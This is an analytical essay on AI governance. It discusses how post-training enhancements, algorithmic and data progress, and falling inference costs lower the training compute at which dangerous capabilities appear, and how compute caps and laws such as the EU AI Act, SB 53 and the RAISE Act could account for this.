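A developer can roughly measure how much dangerous training material contributes to a model's abilities by reducing it. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had been trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker probably couldn't get a quick improvement by adding the missing text back. They also say its absence might make their own test fall short of the worst case, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

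That comparison doesn't cover data the developer never had. Goemans and colleagues use the term asset gain for the improvement a model gets from restricted data, expertise or equipment that its developers and testers lack. Their examples include classified information on weapons, undisclosed software flaws and a government's private cyber range. A model that looks harmless in a company's tests might perform dangerous tasks much better with such assets.

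As evidence that the effect could be large, they cite Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can help as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. That figure most likely comes from Minerva's gain on the MATH problems, but a direct comparison of models supports a factor of only about 60. Minerva's extra data was also public, and nobody outside a government can say whether classified data would help more or less. Measuring the gain requires both the classified data and the model, and a government that had both would have good reason to keep the result secret.

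Only a few actors hold such assets, so asset gain matters little for a cap aimed at criminals using downloaded models. It matters a great deal for a treaty between states, because each government would have to choose a cap without knowing what the others could add to a model trained just below that cap. Joint testing by developers and national security agencies could reduce this uncertainty, but Goemans and colleagues warn that results for one set of assets are hard to apply to another.

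## Turning the gains into a shifted distribution

An enhancement worth a factor of 10 in training compute moves the danger-onset distribution down by one order of magnitude (OOM). But people apply several enhancements to the same model, the gain from each is uncertain, and a gain measured on a small model may differ on a large one. All the onsets and gains below count only pretraining compute.

### Whether gains multiply

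Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined compute-equivalent gain from several enhancements on any one task is much lower than the product of their individual gains. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and ten gains of 5 multiplied together come to almost ten million. They couldn't check their suspicion, because few papers report results for enhancements both separately and together.

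AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, shows why the number of techniques is a poor guide to their combined gain. Its designers added six improvements one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, which wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. The model solved 6.7% of problems with no improvements and 6.8% with the first three. The next two raised this to 12.4%, and the last, grouping programs by behavior, left it almost unchanged at 12.2%. Together, the six were worth a little more than a sixfold increase in training compute.

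Gains overlap when two enhancements correct the same mistakes. Minerva's extra scientific training was worth a factor of 5 on school word problems, and a separate estimate puts majority voting alone at about 1.7 on the same test. The product is 8.5, but Davidson and colleagues put the combination at 6. The two estimates use different models, so the comparison is rough. Gundlach and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments on small models, although they tested pretraining algorithms instead of enhancements. The combined gain was 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, the combined gain was about two-thirds of what multiplying would predict.

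Reasoning training and longer reasoning overlap more directly. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of about 10 from both together, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gain grew with the thinking budget. Multiplying that gain by another factor for letting the model think 10 times longer would count the gain from longer reasoning twice.

Other enhancements reinforce each other. The smallest PaLM solved only 1.5% of competition problems, too few for majority voting to help much. After Minerva's extra training, majority voting added about 11 points. Part of this gain exists only when the two are used together, so measuring each enhancement alone would miss it.

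Some enhancements also need a large base model. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and putting a few solved examples in the prompt did little for the smaller GPT-3 models. A gain measured on a large model may therefore be absent in a model trained with far less compute than a cap allows.

### The SaferAI forecast

The most explicit attempt to combine gains is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), by Lifland, Becker and Campos for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. It estimated how the total gain available to someone with an open or stolen model had grown since 2020, counting only enhancements that took at most 10% of the original training compute and made each answer at most 100 times more expensive.

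They first reduced each published gain to a guess for an "average task". WebGPT's browser, for example, was worth about 20 on question answering but only 8 on the average task. Within each category, they then raised each new gain to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the earlier gains. A power of 1 counts the new gain in full, and a power of 0 means it adds nothing. Showing a model solved examples was worth 26, and chain-of-thought prompting was worth 3 with a power of 0.5, so the two together were worth 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

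To combine the five categories, they sorted them from the largest gain $G_0$ to the smallest $G_4$ and used

$$G_{\text{total}} = G_0 \times G_1^{M} \times G_2^{M^2} \times G_3^{M^3} \times G_4^{M^4}$$

with $M = 0.6$. The total can't be lower than the largest gain, and each further category counts for less.

| Category | Estimated gain by late 2023 | Power at $M = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Data and fine-tuning | 169 | 1 |
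| Choosing among several answers | 161 | 0.6 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.22 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 |

Multiplying the five gains gives about 860 million. The formula with $M = 0.6$ gives about 45,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 by judgement and call it arbitrary. The formula gives about 1,200 with $M = 0.3$ and about 2.4 million with $M = 0.8$.

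Even the middle figure looks too high. They argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits the gain on that task to less than 4 OOM. Their formula gives a gain above this limit for an average task. Many of the inputs come from papers that chose favorable tests, and neither the adjustment for an average task nor the formula fully corrects for that.

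The one piece of evidence for high values of $M$ is also weak. On a question-answering test, Lifland and colleagues credited the ReAct loop with a gain of 4, the LATS tree search with 400 and the two together with about 1,850, slightly more than the product. But Davidson and colleagues calculated the 400 from the difference between ReAct's score of 32% and LATS's score of 71%. On that reading, the 400 is already a gain on top of ReAct, so the two gains multiply by construction and the result is not evidence of whether the techniques are independent.

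Lifland and colleagues were more interested in how fast the total gain was growing than in its size. With $M = 0.6$, it grew by about 1 OOM a year, and other defensible values of $M$ gave between 0.6 and 1.6 OOMs. They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously, partly because newer enhancements also use more compute, and said the most useful next step would be experiments on combinations of enhancements. Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, again cites the estimate of about tenfold growth a year but advises taking it "very lightly".

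Heim and Koessler expected much smaller gains. They thought enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning is roughly compatible with their view, but it covers only one kind of enhancement, so a total gain of more than tenfold is quite possible.

### Moving the distribution

Dividing by a gain becomes subtraction on a log scale. If $B$ is the base-10 logarithm of the onset without enhancements and $G$ is the combined gain in OOM, then the logarithm of the onset with enhancements is $B - G$.

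Suppose that a forecaster believes the following. All of these inputs are invented.

- $B$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 1.
- $G$ follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gain is probably between a factor of 1 and a factor of 100.
- $B$ and $G$ are independent.

The difference between two independent quantities that each follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 26.5 − 1 = 25.5 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$.

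| | No enhancements | Gain of exactly 1 OOM | Uncertain gain averaging 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of onset below 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7% | 31% | 33% |
| Probability of onset below 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.6% | 6.7% | 9% |
| Cap that carries a 1% risk | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² |

Most of the change comes from the shift in the mean, but uncertainty about the size of the gain matters more at lower training compute. It adds only 2 percentage points to the risk at 10²⁵ FLOP but raises the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP by a third. The training compute cap that holds the risk to 1% is 19 times lower than it would be without enhancements, although the average gain is only a factor of 10.

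The result also depends on how the forecaster combined the gains. Suppose three enhancements are worth exactly 10, 5 and 3 when measured separately, and $B$ is as before.

| Rule for combining | Combined gain | Probability of onset below 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest gain counts | 10 | 7% |
| SaferAI formula with $M = 0.6$ | 39 | 18% |
| All three multiply | 150 | 37% |

Although the three gains are known exactly here, the risk still varies more than fivefold depending on the rule used. No published experiment on a dangerous capability shows which rule is most accurate.

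Using a bell curve for $G$ can also understate risk. Lifland and colleagues suggest that enhancements may help most with skills that models lack almost entirely, such as long-term planning, and that this could justify a long right tail. If there is a 10% chance that the gain averages 3 OOM instead of 1, the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP rises from 9% to 15%.

Assuming that $B$ and $G$ are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because both depend on how much extra pretraining improves a model. If extra pretraining helps less than the forecaster thinks, an unenhanced model needs more compute to become dangerous. The same enhancement is also worth more compute, because matching it with pretraining is harder, so the two errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between $B$ and $G$, the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP is 4%, compared with 9% under independence.

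### Gains that change with scale

So far the gain has been the same for every model. Suppose instead that it grows by 0.25 OOM for every OOM of training compute and equals 1 OOM at 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, with no other uncertainty. For a model trained with $10^x$ FLOP, the gain in OOM is

$$g(x) = 1 + 0.25\,(x - 25.5)$$

The enhancement is then worth a factor of about 4 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 at 10²⁵·⁵ and 24 at 10²⁷. An enhanced model performs like an unenhanced one trained with $10^{x+g(x)}$ FLOP, so the capability first appears when $x + g(x) = B$. Solving for $x$ gives

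$$x = 25.5 + \frac{B - 26.5}{1.25}$$

The mean onset is still 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, but dividing by 1.25 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8. A capability that would have appeared early without enhancements moves down by less than 1 OOM, because models at that scale are small and gain little, while one that would have appeared late moves down by more.

| How the gain changes with each OOM of compute | Standard deviation of the onset | Probability below 10²⁵ FLOP | Probability below 10²⁴ FLOP |
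|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 0.25 OOM | 0.8 | 27% | 3% |
| Stays at 1 OOM | 1 | 31% | 6.7% |
| Shrinks by 0.25 OOM | 1.33 | 35% | 13% |

The average gain at the middle of the distribution is the same in all three cases, but the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP varies more than fourfold. Shifting the whole curve by a fixed amount can therefore give the wrong risk even if the amount is right on average.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models gain more from enhancements. They gained more in the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues and on the harder questions in Starace's comparison, but less in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, partly because a scaffold can turn right answers into wrong ones. Lifland and colleagues report that OpenAI has said GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. They also point out that researchers look for enhancements that suit the newest, largest models, which makes diminishing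 returns on any one model hard to see.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a clear case in which the compute saved by a better pretraining algorithm grew with scale. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer saved a factor of about 8 in compute at a high level of prediction error and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to the training compute of 2017 gives a saving of about 77. The later transformer improvements they tested saved about the same factor at every scale, so savings that grow with scale may be the exception.

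The size of the model used to measure the gain also matters. Many of the 2023 estimates come from small models, such as Toolformer, which took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. If the gain is 1 OOM at 10²³ FLOP and grows at the same rate as before, it reaches 1.25 OOM at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the risk there is about 11% instead of 3%. A growing gain is therefore reassuring if the measurement comes from large models, but concerning if it comes from small ones.

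When gains change with scale, two definitions of the gain give different answers. Davidson and colleagues count the extra training compute that an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, while Gundlach and colleagues count the compute that a developer saves by using the better method. In the growing example, a model trained with 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP and then enhanced matches an unenhanced model trained with 10 times as much. But a developer who wants to match an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP saves only a factor of 6.3, because the enhanced model that does this is smaller and gains less from the enhancement. A danger estimate should use the saving. For a capability with an unenhanced onset of 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, using the factor of 10 would put the enhanced onset at 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP instead of the correct 10²⁴·⁷.

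### Counting an enhancement twice

Subtracting $G$ from $B$ is valid only if $B$ describes models without the enhancements in $G$. Most forecasts start from current models, which already reason at length, call tools and run in competent scaffolds. Extrapolating these models' test scores to a dangerous capability gives an onset that already includes part of the gain. Subtracting all of $G$ counts that part twice and makes danger look closer than the evidence implies.

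In the worked example, suppose that the forecaster estimated the mean of 26.5 from reasoning models, so that it already includes 0.6 of the 1 OOM gain. Only 0.4 OOM remains to subtract. With the same uncertainty as before, the probability of onset below 10²⁴ FLOP is then 3%. Subtracting the whole gain would count 0.6 OOM twice and give 9%. Subtracting nothing would give 0.6%, which is too low because a determined user can add better scaffolds, further fine-tuning and far more inference compute than the tests allowed.

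The estimates by Zhang and colleagues show how much of the gain from post-training a baseline can already contain. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the best 2% of post-trained models score above 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems and above 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge. Pretrained models without post-training score almost as high as the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, but far lower on MATH and on following instructions. Adding post-training gains to a forecast therefore risks little double-counting if the skill depends mainly on knowledge, but a forecast for a skill that depends on reasoning may already include most of those gains.

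Scaffolds create the same problem. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to get the best out of it and 62.2% with much more. A curve fitted to the higher scores already includes the better setup, so the forecaster shouldn't subtract a separate gain for it. METR found no significant difference between elaborate and simple scaffolds, but comparisons like this measure only the gain that remains after a model has learned to use tools. They suit a forecast that starts from such models and would understate the total gain in a forecast that starts from plain pretrained models.

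Estimates of yearly progress can also include gains from post-training enhancements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of finished models with their scores on a general index. Those models have already been post-trained, so the 60-fold figure includes at least part of the gain from post-training. Multiplying it by SaferAI's figure of tenfold a year would imply that the compute needed for a capability falls 600-fold each year, but would count much of the post-training progress twice. In 2025, Lifland recommended including enhancements only to the extent that other estimates leave them out. Estimates based on pretraining loss leave them out.

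The cleanest way to remove the double counting would be to estimate $B$ from plain pretrained models and then subtract every enhancement, but compute predicts the scores of plain models less well, so the starting point would be less certain. Starting from current models gives a better fit, but then $G$ should include only what someone could add to those models.

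## How the compute needed for a capability falls over time

The invented distribution in the last section, with a mean of 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.118 orders of magnitude (OOM), applies to a single year. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year they can reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this software progress, and their central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Most estimates count only pretraining compute, as the invented example does.

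### How an estimate goes out of date

In the simplest case, the distribution shifts without changing shape. If better methods cut the compute needed for every capability to a third, the distribution shifts down by 0.48 orders of magnitude, and a forecaster who knows the rate of improvement can correct an old estimate by subtraction.

Progress may also help some training runs more than others, which would change the curve's shape, as enhancements do when their gain depends on scale. Suppose a year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for a capability that now needs 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, by 28 for one that needs 10²⁷ and by 3.5 for one that needs 10²⁴. The probability that the onset lies below 10²⁴ FLOP then rises from 9% to 26%. It would rise to 33% if the factor were 10 at every scale, and to 37% if the smallest runs had the largest reductions.

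A model trained with less compute can also be more capable than contemporaries trained with more, in which case FLOP no longer ranks models correctly. Moving or reshaping the curve doesn't fix this, because models trained in the same year with the same number of FLOP then have very different abilities.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines 38 tests into one capability score. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5 was about a year ahead of GPT-4.5.

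The reason was post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With reasoning training, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI probably couldn't apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale in time, because that would have required more experiments and more training data.

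The ranking failed because the two models were trained in different ways. More compute still tends to produce a better model when the method stays the same. But a regulator who found GPT-4.5 harmless in testing would have been wrong to conclude that every model trained with less compute was harmless too.

Epoch AI expected the usual ranking to return once developers had learned to use much more compute for post-training. That had not fully happened by late 2026. Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

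### First appearance and later minimum

The "compute needed for a capability" can mean the training compute of the first model that had the capability, which never changes. It can also mean the least compute anyone could use to train such a model in a given year, which keeps falling.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calculates that the newer model took about a tenth as much compute to train. The newer model reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to run. But the two models scored about the same before post-training, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop in training compute.

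A cap on training compute that stays in force for years must be below the minimum compute needed for a dangerous capability, which falls over time. Suppose that such a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that governments then cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that amount. If the minimum starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year, it reaches the cap in just over four years. At tenfold a year it takes two years, and at sixtyfold less than 14 months. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that many people know. The minimum can therefore stop falling, but it is unlikely to rise.

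MIRI calls the fall in this minimum catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier, the rate at which better algorithms improve the most capable models. Catch-up is often easier because later developers can train on the first model's answers and know that the goal is achievable. A related sign of its speed is that models that run on a consumer graphics card reach frontier performance within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

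If a model trained before the cap already has the capability, later developers may be able to learn from that model, and the catch-up rate applies. Otherwise, developers under the cap have no such model to learn from, and the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast the minimum training compute for the capability falls.

### About threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted their formula for effective compute to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The results measured each model's error in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, or a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After a later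 update to the data, the interval became 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

The method assumes that all developers have equally good software in a given year. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the gains from software to compute, and the estimate is too low. If developers with less compute compensate with better algorithms, the estimate is too high. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

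The data also can't show whether the curve only moved or also changed shape. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their formula, and those in which the benefit of extra compute changes over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose.

### From sixfold to sixtyfold

Text prediction is a poor measure of what recent models can do, so later studies use scores on tests of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates a model's capability score $S$ to its training compute $F$ by

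$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ the quality of the software. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. The study's averages, $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, give

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weak point is $k$, which is estimated from twelve of Meta's Llama models in three families. The first two families give annual rates of 5 and 4. The third gives 20 because extra compute seemed to help its models less, so the formula attributes more progress to software. The range is 1 to 50 when the uncertainty within each family is included. A simpler calculation in the same study, which tracks the smallest compute that reaches each score, gives a median of 10 and a range of 2 to 400.

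MIRI's December 2025 estimate uses this simpler approach with more models. It combines scores from Artificial Analysis's general index with compute estimates from Epoch AI. At every five-point step on the index, MIRI selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average weighted towards the levels with better data gives 57-fold, the source of the headline figure of 60. The post's overall judgement is lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

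The individual slopes range from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold a year at another. The first model at the 30,000-fold level was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. MIRI acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Anson Ho gives a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies 5¹²-fold progress a year, or about 240 million-fold.

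Errors in the compute estimates also push the result up. The method keeps the model with the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute Epoch AI underestimated is likely to set the trend. An early version of the analysis found that the compute needed fell 200-fold a year, until MIRI corrected a few such mistakes.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, criticised the estimate. He first argued that it depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When MIRI reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objections, which are harder to answer, are that developers increasingly tune models to popular tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models use more inference compute, which makes their training look more efficient than it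 was.

Even so, Shah agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, and he and MIRI made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI predicted that the least compute needed for that score would fall 20-fold over the next year, to around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted a 13-fold fall, to around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, though he expected the measure to overstate true catch-up.

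Ho's own best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the other estimates, it is meant to account for all training compute, including post-training. He based it on judgement after reviewing the literature and warned that it might change from day to day. One direct comparison implies a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

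### Better data and larger runs

If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the differences between the two models' algorithms could explain a drop that large. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress came from training larger models.

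Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data by training small models, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of published training recipes and public text datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, or only 1.57 a year, well below the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied. The experiment left out expert-written data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and its scores came from fairly easy tests.

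Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability fell 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. An earlier version of their paper, which Ho discusses, gave 2.23-fold a year. Most of the saving comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, which was worth a factor of about 350 at 2023 levels of compute. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The saving is smaller for smaller training runs, and could be as low as 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

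These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extended the trends to 10²² and beyond. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic but still gives the result considerable weight.

A separate check gives a similar rate. In 2026, a programmer could match the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with $43,000 originally. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, guesses that this 600-fold saving consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making fuller use of the chips and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The essay also argues that some higher estimates, including the fourfold a year that Anthropic's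 chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested, probably count hardware gains as software progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 under the actual growth in training compute with gains at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with growing compute, doubling every 7 months. At constant compute it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, which is a little under twofold a year. A cap that kept training runs from growing would therefore stay effective for longer than the threefold annual rate suggests.

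A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still let developers keep most of the gains they already have from the transformer, because it is nearly 80 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. The cap would remove the extra compute savings that come from training ever larger models. It might also slow the discovery of new methods, since methods that help mainly in large runs show little benefit in small ones.

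Some algorithmic improvements work without extra scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size together saved a factor of 3.5 in compute on a model with 165 million parameters. He concludes that such gains make compute thresholds harder to set, because capabilities can improve below them. Filtering the training data may even help small runs more than large ones, since Patel and Han suggest that small models have less capacity to spare for poor text. If so, better training data would shift the lower end of the danger-onset distribution the most, and a cautious cap depends on that end.

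### Progress in post-training

None of these estimates captures post-training well, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Ho lists only one annual figure for post-training, Anthropic's estimate of threefold, which the company calls informal and doesn't explain.

Ho and colleagues' estimate understates how fast the compute needed for a capability falls, because it misses every gain from better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The estimates based on test scores include those gains but overstate the fall, because they mostly leave out the compute behind them. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, pretraining compute didn't change across these models while their scores kept rising. A method that counts only pretraining FLOP would attribute the whole rise to software, including the part that came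 from using far more compute for reinforcement learning.

The best models have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained 6. A rate measured over this period therefore depends heavily on the introduction of reasoning, which can happen only once.

### Falling inference prices

The price of running a model that reaches a given test score is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls 5-fold to 10-fold each year, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is the same. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index and found that it fell by a median of 73-fold a year.

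The gap comes partly from differences in method. Giving more weight to the better-fitting slopes changes Ruiloba Portilla's average to 32,000-fold, because one group of models includes o1, which was extremely expensive when it came out. Without that group, the weighted average is 27-fold. Prices per token fall faster than prices per task, since newer models often write more tokens. Competition between companies also lowers prices without any technical progress.

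Adding these price falls to software progress as a further shift of the distribution would count some of the same progress twice. Much of the fall happens because newer, smaller models can do what larger ones did before, and the training estimates already include this. The cost of running a fixed set of weights falls more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips improve about 1.3-fold a year, so a user with a constant budget could buy 0.11 OOM more inference compute each year. At Ord's exchange rate of 0.7, this is worth about 0.08 OOM of training compute, far less than the 0.48 OOM from threefold software progress. Faster inference software would add to the 0.08 OOM.

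### The example one year later

A forecaster moves the invented distribution forward by a year by subtracting the base-10 logarithm of the yearly rate from the mean. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the mean drops from 25.5 to 24.5 and the standard deviation stays at 1.118. The table assumes that the rate is known exactly and stays constant.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Onset below 10²⁴ FLOP after one year | Onset below 10²⁴ FLOP after three years | Cap that carries a 1% risk after one year |
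|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% | 8 × 10²² |
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 12% | 21% | 5 × 10²² |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 18% | 48% | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 33% | 91% | 8 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 60% | over 99% | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the tenfold rate, a government that wanted to keep the risk at 9% would have to lower its cap tenfold each year, from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after the first year. For a 1% risk, the cap would already be below 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in about a week. Barnett warns that if progress continued unabated, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could no longer find training runs by tracking chips.

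At first, uncertainty about the rate matters less than the rate itself. Treating Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for the rate as a bell curve on a log scale widens the standard deviation from 1.118 to 1.24. The risk at 10²⁴ FLOP after one year is then 34%, almost the same as before, but the cap for a 1% risk halves to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the rate is constant but unknown, the error it adds to a forecast grows each year, so a three-year forecast is much less certain than a one-year forecast.

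The higher rows probably also count some gains twice, because the example had already subtracted 1 OOM for post-training enhancements and the rates from test scores include the arrival of reasoning models. If reasoning gave a tenfold gain, spread evenly over the two and a half years of MIRI's data, it accounts for 0.4 OOM a year. Removing it lowers the average yearly rate from 57-fold to about 23-fold and the median from 16-fold to about 6-fold. If Epoch AI's tenfold rate contains the same gain, removing it lowers that rate to fourfold, and the risk at 10²⁴ FLOP after one year is 21% instead of 33%.

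That correction is right only if the gain was a one-time event. If developers find another method as valuable as reasoning every few years, the higher rate better predicts the long-run trend, and removing the gain would make a cap look safer than it is.

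## Ways to keep a compute-based danger estimate usable

Better algorithms and data, larger inference budgets, and new enhancements all lower the danger onset $C^*(t, I, E)$ after someone has estimated it. Each fix that lawyers and researchers have proposed addresses only some of these changes. Training compute here includes post-training, except in the invented distribution with a mean of 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP, which counts only pretraining.

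### Counting more of the compute

A rule that counts only pretraining gives developers a reason to move compute to other stages. The EU's AI Act explicitly counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

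California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, which has no distillation clause.

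These differences can determine whether a training process exceeds a compute cap. In the earlier example of a model learning from its own answers, generating the attempts took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on the best ones took 6 × 10²². The whole process would exceed a 10²⁴ cap under the European wording but fall far below it under a rule that counts only training. Counting reinforcement learning usually changes the total much less.

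The compute used to train teacher models is harder to count. The European wording covers the compute that produces a teacher's answers, but doesn't mention the compute that trained the teacher. Counting the training compute of GPT-4, one of the teachers of Microsoft's Orca, would raise Orca's total more than 200-fold, to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a 10²⁴ FLOP cap counted teachers in full, nobody could legally distill a frontier model. That may be the right rule for a treaty, but the web now contains so much model-written text that a developer may not know which teachers its data came from. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

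Even a perfect count measures only how much compute went into a model. It doesn't track how much compute it takes to build a dangerous model, which falls as algorithms improve, and it leaves out scaffolds and the compute that users add later.

### Naming the year and the budget

A forecaster can also state the conditions that the estimate assumes, such as "10²⁵·⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2026, ten million tokens per task and the best public scaffolds." The estimate will still go out of date, but readers can see which assumptions to update.

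Developers could label their safety tests in the same way. *The Inference Gap*, a paper on how extra inference compute undermines AI rules, proposes capability tests that account for the inference budget, because a test at one fixed budget misses what the same weights can do with more. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since the limit of its capabilities is increasingly hard to find.

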